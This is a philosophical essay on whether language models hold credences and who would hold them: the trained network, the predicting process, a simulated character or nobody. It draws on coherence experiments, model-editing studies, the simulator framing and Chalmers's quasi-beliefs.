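Hofweber and colleagues observe that a model that contradicts itself may be failing to be rational, or it may have successfully learned the contradictions in ordinary training text. Researchers can try to tell which explanation is right by controlling what text the model is trained on.

Betz and Richardson measured the credences of their T5 models using an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which work like "is shorter than" and "is taller than". They simulated 15 authors for each of 60 bodies of text. Each author ranked the named items consistently, but the authors disagreed to varying degrees. To measure a model's credence that a is shorter than b, the researchers hid the relation between the two names and recorded the probability the model gave to "is shorter than". Because the language has only two relations, they didn't have to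 account for synonyms or hedges.

After pretraining, the models' credences were incoherent, although every author was consistent. A credence could depend on the order in which the prompt listed the same facts, and the credences violated a form of the multiplication rule, which relates the probability of one claim given another to the probability of each. The credences in a sentence and its negation did add up to about 1, but this is weak evidence of rationality because negating a sentence in this language only swaps one relation for the other, so both credences come from the same softmax.

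Another of their tests required the credence that a is shorter than c to be at least the product of the credences that a is shorter than b and that b is shorter than c. Some models violated this in more than 15% of cases, but a coherent person can violate it too. Suppose she thinks three rankings, from shortest to tallest, are equally likely: a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Her credence is ⅔ that a is shorter than b and ⅔ that b is shorter than c, so the product is 4/9. But a is shorter than c in only one of the rankings, so her credence in that is ⅓. Betz and Richardson say this condition is not a rule of probability, and violations of it should count for less than the failures on order and multiplication.

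The researchers then trained the models on their own writing. Each model wrote texts that began from sentences it gave high probabilities, and the researchers trained it on a selection of these texts, mixed with some of the original text. Over 300 steps, this made the models' credences noticeably more coherent. The researchers then introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own writing came to accept the new sentence and adjusted related credences, without becoming less coherent by the probability tests. The adjustments followed Bayes's theorem only loosely, and Betz and Richardson describe the models as "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". Models trained only on the new sentence became badly incoherent.

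The experiment supports Betz and Richardson's view that coherence can come from predicting words, without a separate component to enforce it. But it also shows that coherence can grow without any reward for truth, since the self-training only fitted a model to texts it had written or already seen. Coherence doesn't require belief either, since a novelist can remove the contradictions from a plot without believing the story.

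Another study, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), used partly synthetic text to examine how models should revise their beliefs. As Hofweber and colleagues summarise the results, the model's probabilities became more incoherent as its training text did. They think this largely supports the idea that norms of rationality affect models. The support is weak, because a model that only predicted text would show the same pattern. A model that was more coherent than its training text would be better evidence.

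The study also found that current methods of changing a model's beliefs fall far short of what an ideal Bayesian would do. For example, David Fincher directed both *Fight Club* and *Seven*. If developers edit a model's weights so that it names Tarantino as the director of *Fight Club*, its credence that the same person directed both films should fall. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* stresses that many edits have consequences nobody can list in advance, which makes it hard to say what a correct revision would be.

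A poor result after an edit may not show that a model is bad at revising its beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that an edit is a change developers make to a model, not the model's response to evidence, though its credences should still be coherent afterward. They also say that Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. Text in the prompt seems a reasonable candidate, as in the coin-flip experiments.

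### The case for model credences

None of this settles whether models have credences. Keeling and Street put little weight on models' reports of their own confidence, because these may be imitation. They see more promise in arguing that credences are the best explanation of what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment using commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Perhaps it can do this because it has internal states that amount to degrees of confidence about where things are.

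They call this a possible explanation but doubt that it is yet the best one, because statistical patterns in language might be enough for the task. They are also cautious about probes, which might predict truth from states that aren't beliefs, such as desires whose strength happened to correlate with what is true. But they see no reason to rule out credences just because a model is made of silicon. If a credence is whatever plays a certain role in a system's processing, a computer could have one, just as a brain could. They therefore judge model credences plausible but unproven.

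More recently, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested a similar explanation. It infers a single hidden degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and checks whether this predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The paper concludes that highly capable models are "usefully described as holding beliefs", and that these predictions generally work better for more capable models. This strengthens the case for credences, because if one number predicts a model's responses to many different prompts, a credence is a simpler explanation than a separate habit for each prompt.

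The result fits the evidence claim better than the world claim, because researchers infer the predictive number from several outputs, and it need not equal any single token probability. That might satisfy a follower of Savage, but a mentalist would still want to find the state inside the network that represents the number.

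## Who would hold the credences

Suppose researchers found a number that predicted a model's behaviour, and even found the internal state behind it. They would still have to say whose credence it was. The question hardly arises for a person, who has one mind and usually writes in her own name. A language model can continue a textbook, a joke or a stranger's diary, so there are at least four possible answers:

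1. The trained network, meaning the fixed weights that developers use in every conversation.
2. The predicting process, meaning what the network does when it runs on one particular text.
3. The author or character whose words the model is predicting.
4. Nobody.

### The flat-Earth case

Suppose a base model receives a text that breaks off after "The Earth is", with no sign of who wrote it. Of the people who might have written it, 90% would continue with "round" with a probability of 0.99. The other 10% think the Earth is flat and would write "round" with a probability of only 0.05. A model with the lowest possible log loss then gives each word its average probability over the authors, weighted by how likely each author is:

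P(next | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next | author, text)

For "round" this gives 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.896.

If each author's chance of writing "round" equals her credence that the Earth is round, then each author in the first group has a credence of 0.99 and each in the second has 0.05, so no author has a credence near 0.896. This assumption is a simplification, because habits such as reporting bias also affect what real authors write.

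If the 0.896 is a credence at all, it can only be a credence about the text. A person who knew nothing about the Earth and trusted a randomly chosen author might arrive at 0.896 as a credence about the Earth's shape, but the model's probability changes with evidence about the author alone. Suppose the text opens in the style of a school textbook, without mentioning the Earth's shape, and the first group uses this style 111 times as often as the second. The odds that the author belongs to the first group rise from 9:1 to 999:1, and the probability of "round" becomes 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.989. With an opening that made the second group 90% likely, it would be 0.144. Both openings provide information about the author but none about the Earth, much as with Dragonevskiy's two writers.

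| Candidate | Credence that "round" comes next | Credence that the Earth is round |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | None until it runs on a text | Perhaps close to 1 after every opening, but the output doesn't reveal it |
| Predicting process | 0.896, or 0.989 after the textbook opening | None that the output reveals |
| Author or character | Not needed, since she chooses the word | 0.99 in one group and 0.05 in the other |
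| Nobody | None | None |

### Inferring the author

The formula comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt containing "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Nobody trained it on prompts like this, which put unrelated people side by side in a way that ordinary writers don't.

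Xie and colleagues suppose that each document in the training text has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a Wikipedia biography, in which a nationality follows a name. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Their equation is the same as the one above, with concepts in place of authors and an integral in place of the sum. As examples accumulate in the prompt, the probability concentrates on the concept that fits them, just as it concentrated on the first group of authors after the textbook opening. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference.

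They prove that the inference succeeds, assuming that the model fits the training distribution exactly, the prompt's concept is among those behind the training text, and the examples distinguish it well enough from the others. They also trained small networks on artificial text with this structure. The networks learned in context, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts. Larger networks learned in context more accurately than smaller ones, even when their pretraining loss was the same. The theory doesn't explain this difference, because it concerns only the training distribution and not the network that fits it.

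The formula is an instance of the law of total probability, so it holds for the text however the network makes its predictions. The figure of 0.896 would also be correct if every author wrote "round" 89.6% of the time, and a network could output it without representing any authors.

The two populations differ in whether an author's first choice of word changes the probability of her second. Suppose the same author has to complete the sentence again later in the text, and her second choice depends only on which group she belongs to. If she wrote "round" the first time, she very probably belongs to the first group, and the probability that she writes "round" again rises to 0.985. If she wrote something else, the probability of "round" falls to 0.131. In the uniform population, it stays at 0.896 either way. A model whose probabilities moved to about 0.985 and 0.131 would be tracking something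 about the author.

Base models seem to track who wrote a text. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus mentions a prompt that doesn't refer to the internet forum LessWrong, but for which the base version of GPT-4 gave substantial probability only to people who comment there. This is an anecdote about one prompt, but it illustrates a high P(author | text).

There is also evidence that models don't update exactly as the formula requires. Under the formula, the two later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to arise, average to the present one: 0.896 × 0.985 + 0.104 × 0.131 = 0.896. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A person who expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, should be more confident today. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites researchers who found that language models violate this property and concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Gupta and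 colleagues' coin-flip experiments showed broadly Bayesian updating, so the departures may be modest. Still, if a predicting process had credences about authors, those credences would not be perfectly coherent.

### The simulator and the simulated

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes a simulator, here a model trained to predict text, from its simulacra, which include the people, conversations and scenes that appear when a program samples from the model. janus compares the model to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to her and not to the laws of physics, even though they governed every movement of her pen. Another student, subject to the same laws, may have passed. Similarly, one network can produce a geographer's lecture and a flat-earther's pamphlet, and it would be a mistake to ascribe the opinions in either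 to the network.

The essay also rejects the idea that the network is like an actor whose only desire is to play its roles well. An agent that valued accurate prediction should want text to be easier to predict, and should write predictable text when it can. But pretraining never samples the network's own text, so nothing rewards the network for making its task easier.

If janus is right, the predicting process is hard to count as a believer on several accounts of credence. Savage derives credences from preferences, and this process has none. Mentalists usually take credences to work together with desires. The process could still have credences in a weaker sense, as states that track how likely a word is and respond to evidence, but then a weather-forecasting formula may have them too.

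The comparison with physics is less convincing as a reason to exclude the trained network. The student's exam answers are stored in her brain, not in the laws of physics. The words "The Earth is" contain no information about the Earth's shape, so the geographer's answer has to come from the network's weights. *Simulators* acknowledges that the model stores a vast amount of knowledge, and warns that the claim that only the simulated things have knowledge can't be carried over unchanged from physics.

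To have its own credence about the Earth, a network would need a state that stays the same whoever it is predicting. Something similar exists in a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner recount that researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activations, and that when they altered the activations to flip one square, its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. A good player and a bad player face the same board, so this state isn't a player's opinion. Later work found that the network tracked the board with a large collection of local rules, some of them in conflict, rather than one consistent procedure.

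Researchers could run one network on texts by geographers and by flat-earthers and look for a similar state about the Earth's shape. As with the director of *Fight Club*, the network's state for the fact would have to be separate from any state for what the writer believes.

### Characters

People using a language model usually think of themselves as talking to an assistant or a companion with a manner and apparent opinions, not to a simulator. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) call these assistants and companions characters. Citing work by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, they describe characters as entities that a model simulates or role-plays and that at least seem to have stable dispositions. They argue that characters may really have beliefs, desires and intentions.

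The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the character that seems to last through a conversation is an illusion. Companies run copies of a model in many places, so a data centre in Vancouver might produce the first reply, one in Virginia the second and one in Texas the third. Only the transcript passes from one reply to the next. Birch allows that a model might have momentary mental states, but he denies that a mind persists through the conversation.

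Keeling and Street answer that Birch is wrong to look for the character inside a machine, because it exists in the conversation. If a user tells the assistant that she dislikes violent films, and the assistant later steers her away from *Fight Club*, its later state depends on its earlier one, as continuity requires, wherever the computation took place. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that passes from one man to the next.

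Their positive argument relies on Daniel Dennett's view that something has mental states if ascribing them lets us predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. If a brother joined him on the island and each privately predicted what Wilson would think, they would have no reason to agree, because nothing the ball does could show either of them to be wrong. By contrast, two people who predict whether an assistant will refuse a request can both check their predictions against its reply.

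Successful prediction alone isn't enough to attribute a mind, though, as Keeling and Street show with a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*. Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and her friend Callum can predict the queen's next move from the queen's desires. But he can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the queen, which also explain what happens when Roberta steps out of the role. Since Roberta's mind explains all of this, Callum doesn't need to posit a separate mind for the queen.

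Keeling and Street deny that the same is true of a language model, with the network as the player and the assistant as the role, because they think the network has no unified psychology. They cite evidence from Marks and colleagues (2026) that, outside dialogues between a user and the assistant, post-trained models behave much like pretrained ones, for example by producing structured data that makes no sense as the behaviour of someone with beliefs and desires. They conclude that the assistant has no player like Roberta behind it, and that the assistant's own mental states explain its behaviour.

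The reply counts against a hidden personality, but a network could store a degree of confidence about the Earth without having a personality. In that case, the character might draw on the network's credences whenever it spoke sincerely. Keeling and Street also mention a study by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) that found internal representations of whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the dialogue. These representations didn't by themselves persistently track any particular person's feelings. If representations of confidence work similarly, the same state could represent the assistant's confidence in one sentence and the user's in the next.

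Keeling and Street claim only that characters plausibly have minds if something like Dennett's view is correct, and they don't argue for that view. Their examples involve beliefs, desires and dispositions, not degrees of belief. To show that a character has a credence of 0.7 about Fincher, one would need to show that ascribing 0.7 predicts its behaviour better than ascribing a plain belief plus a habit of hedging.

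A base model raises another difficulty, because no particular character exists yet when the text stops at "The Earth is". If the program happens to draw "flat", the share of likely authors who belong to the first group falls from 90% to about 9%, and the text will probably continue as a flat-earther's. When a person writes "flat", she already believes it, and her belief explains the word. Here the random draw came before the believer, if there is one, so the character's opinion can explain the rest of the text but not the word "flat".

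### Quasi-beliefs

We can answer many questions about a model's behaviour without deciding whether it has a mind. For example, a programmer may want to know whether an assistant takes the computer to be running Linux or Windows, because it will write different code in each case. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" for such cases. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, by a suitable method, as that of something that believes p. Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, whereas Dennett holds that believing something consists in meeting nearly the same condition.

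Chalmers also argues that the thing we talk to is a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) sets out the alternatives he considers: the model in general, the hardware that runs it, and a virtual instance of the model that may be spread over several machines. The thread view better explains how opinions can differ between conversations. If one user persuades the assistant that Tarantino directed *Fight Club* and another doesn't, both conversations use the same weights and possibly the same hardware. But the threads are different, so Chalmers can ascribe the two opinions to two quasi-agents without contradiction.

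We could extend the idea to degrees and say that a thread has a quasi-credence of 0.7 in a claim if its behaviour is best interpreted as having a credence of 0.7 in it. That number wouldn't have to match any token probability. In the flat-Earth case, a thread in which a geographer has been speaking for several pages would have a quasi-credence near 1 that the Earth is round, even if her style made "spherical" the most likely next word and left "round" at 0.2.

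The term is less useful for deciding whether anyone is really 70% confident. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* argues that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. The definition is also very inclusive. Millière and Buckner describe Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a huge list of possible exchanges. Its replies could be as easy to interpret as a person's, so even this machine would have quasi-beliefs, and perhaps quasi-credences. Language models are not such machines, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But establishing that difference requires examining how they produce their answers, because both would have quasi-beliefs.

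### The case for nobody

Someone who thinks nobody holds the credences can still accept all the mathematics. The model's probability of 0.896 for "round" is a good estimate of how often that word comes next, and people can use it as they use a tide table. Millière and Buckner describe the usual sceptical position, that ascribing beliefs to language models is a category error that comes from treating them as human. Fictionalists hold a milder position, that talk of a model's beliefs is a useful pretence.

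One sceptical argument starts from the point that a network with nothing added to it predicts sequences of words, some of which happen to state facts. Someone could know that "Fincher" usually follows "*Fight Club* was directed by" in English text without knowing who directed the film. People can compare a sentence with the world, ask somebody else or look it up, and change their minds. The bare network can't do any of these things, so it can't treat a sentence as true rather than as likely.

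This argument against the bare network is plausible but incomplete. Learning which words follow others may have left the network with states that represent the film as well as the text, and researchers are using probes and interventions to find out whether it has. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence for internal representations. Goldstein and Levinstein think it less clear that these amount to beliefs, partly because models' answers vary with the prompt. They also dispute the sceptical claim that a system that takes in only text can't understand prompts about the external world.

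The argument that a language model cannot check what is true also weakens as developers extend the model. A model that can search the web, run a program or examine a photograph can check a sentence and correct itself. Any beliefs would then belong to the whole system, including its tools and memory, rather than to the weights alone. Sceptics who rely on this argument should therefore be less confident about today's assistants than about a base model that only continues text.

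According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject scepticism altogether. They argue from the everyday observation that models answer questions. Answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, they say, so anyone with good reason to say that a model answered has good reason to say that it believes something. The flat-Earth case shows a limit to this argument. When a base model continues an interview with a flat-earther, the text contains an answer, but the interviewee is the one who gives it. Even if answering requires a believer, we still have to determine which candidate answered.

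### One character after post-training

Post-training seems to settle that question in favour of one character. A base model can continue a text as almost anyone, whereas a post-trained model usually speaks as an assistant with a fairly constant manner. *janus simulators* describes a model trained with RLHF as a simulator that successfully simulates an agent. In terms of the mixture formula, post-training would select one author from the many that pretraining made available. If a single character c has all the weight, the sum has only one term:

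P(next | text) = P(next | c, text)

The output probability is then how likely the character is to choose those words. It can be low even when the character is certain, as with the geographer who prefers "spherical". One would have to judge the character's confidence from what it says and does.

Rewards change how characters write as well as which characters are selected. If "round" earns one extra point of reward in the original mixture, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5 as in the earlier RLHF example, the probability of "round" rises from 0.896 to 0.985 at the optimum. Part of the increase comes from selection, since the first group's share of the weight goes from 90% to 98%. The rest comes from changes within the groups. In the second group, the probability of "round" rises from 0.05 to 0.28, so its members no longer write like the flat-earthers in the training text, even though nothing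 has changed their minds. A post-trained character can likewise have habits of speech that don't belong to anyone with its opinions, such as sounding certain because raters liked it.

The selection is also incomplete. Evidence from Marks and colleagues suggests that the assistant may be absent when the model produces something other than dialogue. A user can also ask the assistant to write a flat-earther's speech, in which "flat" will be very probable. The comparison with Roberta and her queen works well here, with the assistant as the player. If the assistant says that the Earth is round as soon as the speech is over, we don't need to credit the flat-earther with a mind to explain what happened.

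Suppose post-training has fixed one character, whose credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is 0.6. Whenever anyone asks who directed it, the character writes, "Probably David Fincher, but I'm only about 60% sure." The probability of this whole answer is close to 1, but the 60% stated in it matches the character's credence, so Wagner and Abend's advice to rely on a written probability works for this character.

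Now suppose the character always gives its best guess and writes just "David Fincher". The answer no longer shows any doubt, but the character might still say it is unsure when asked, refuse certain bets, or look up the film before printing a poster. We can therefore infer a character's credences from what it says only if we also consider its replies to other questions and its choices.

The hardest case is a character that adds "I'm fairly sure" to every answer, right or wrong, and shows no difference in confidence on any other test. We would assume that a person who talked like this had some degree of confidence that she wasn't showing. But if the character exists only in the conversation, and nothing it could say or do there would distinguish a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.9, a follower of Dennett has no reason to ascribe either. A mentalist could still search the network's activations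 for a credence. If she found a state that corresponded to 0.6, she would have to decide whether that credence belonged to the character, which never expresses it, or to the network.
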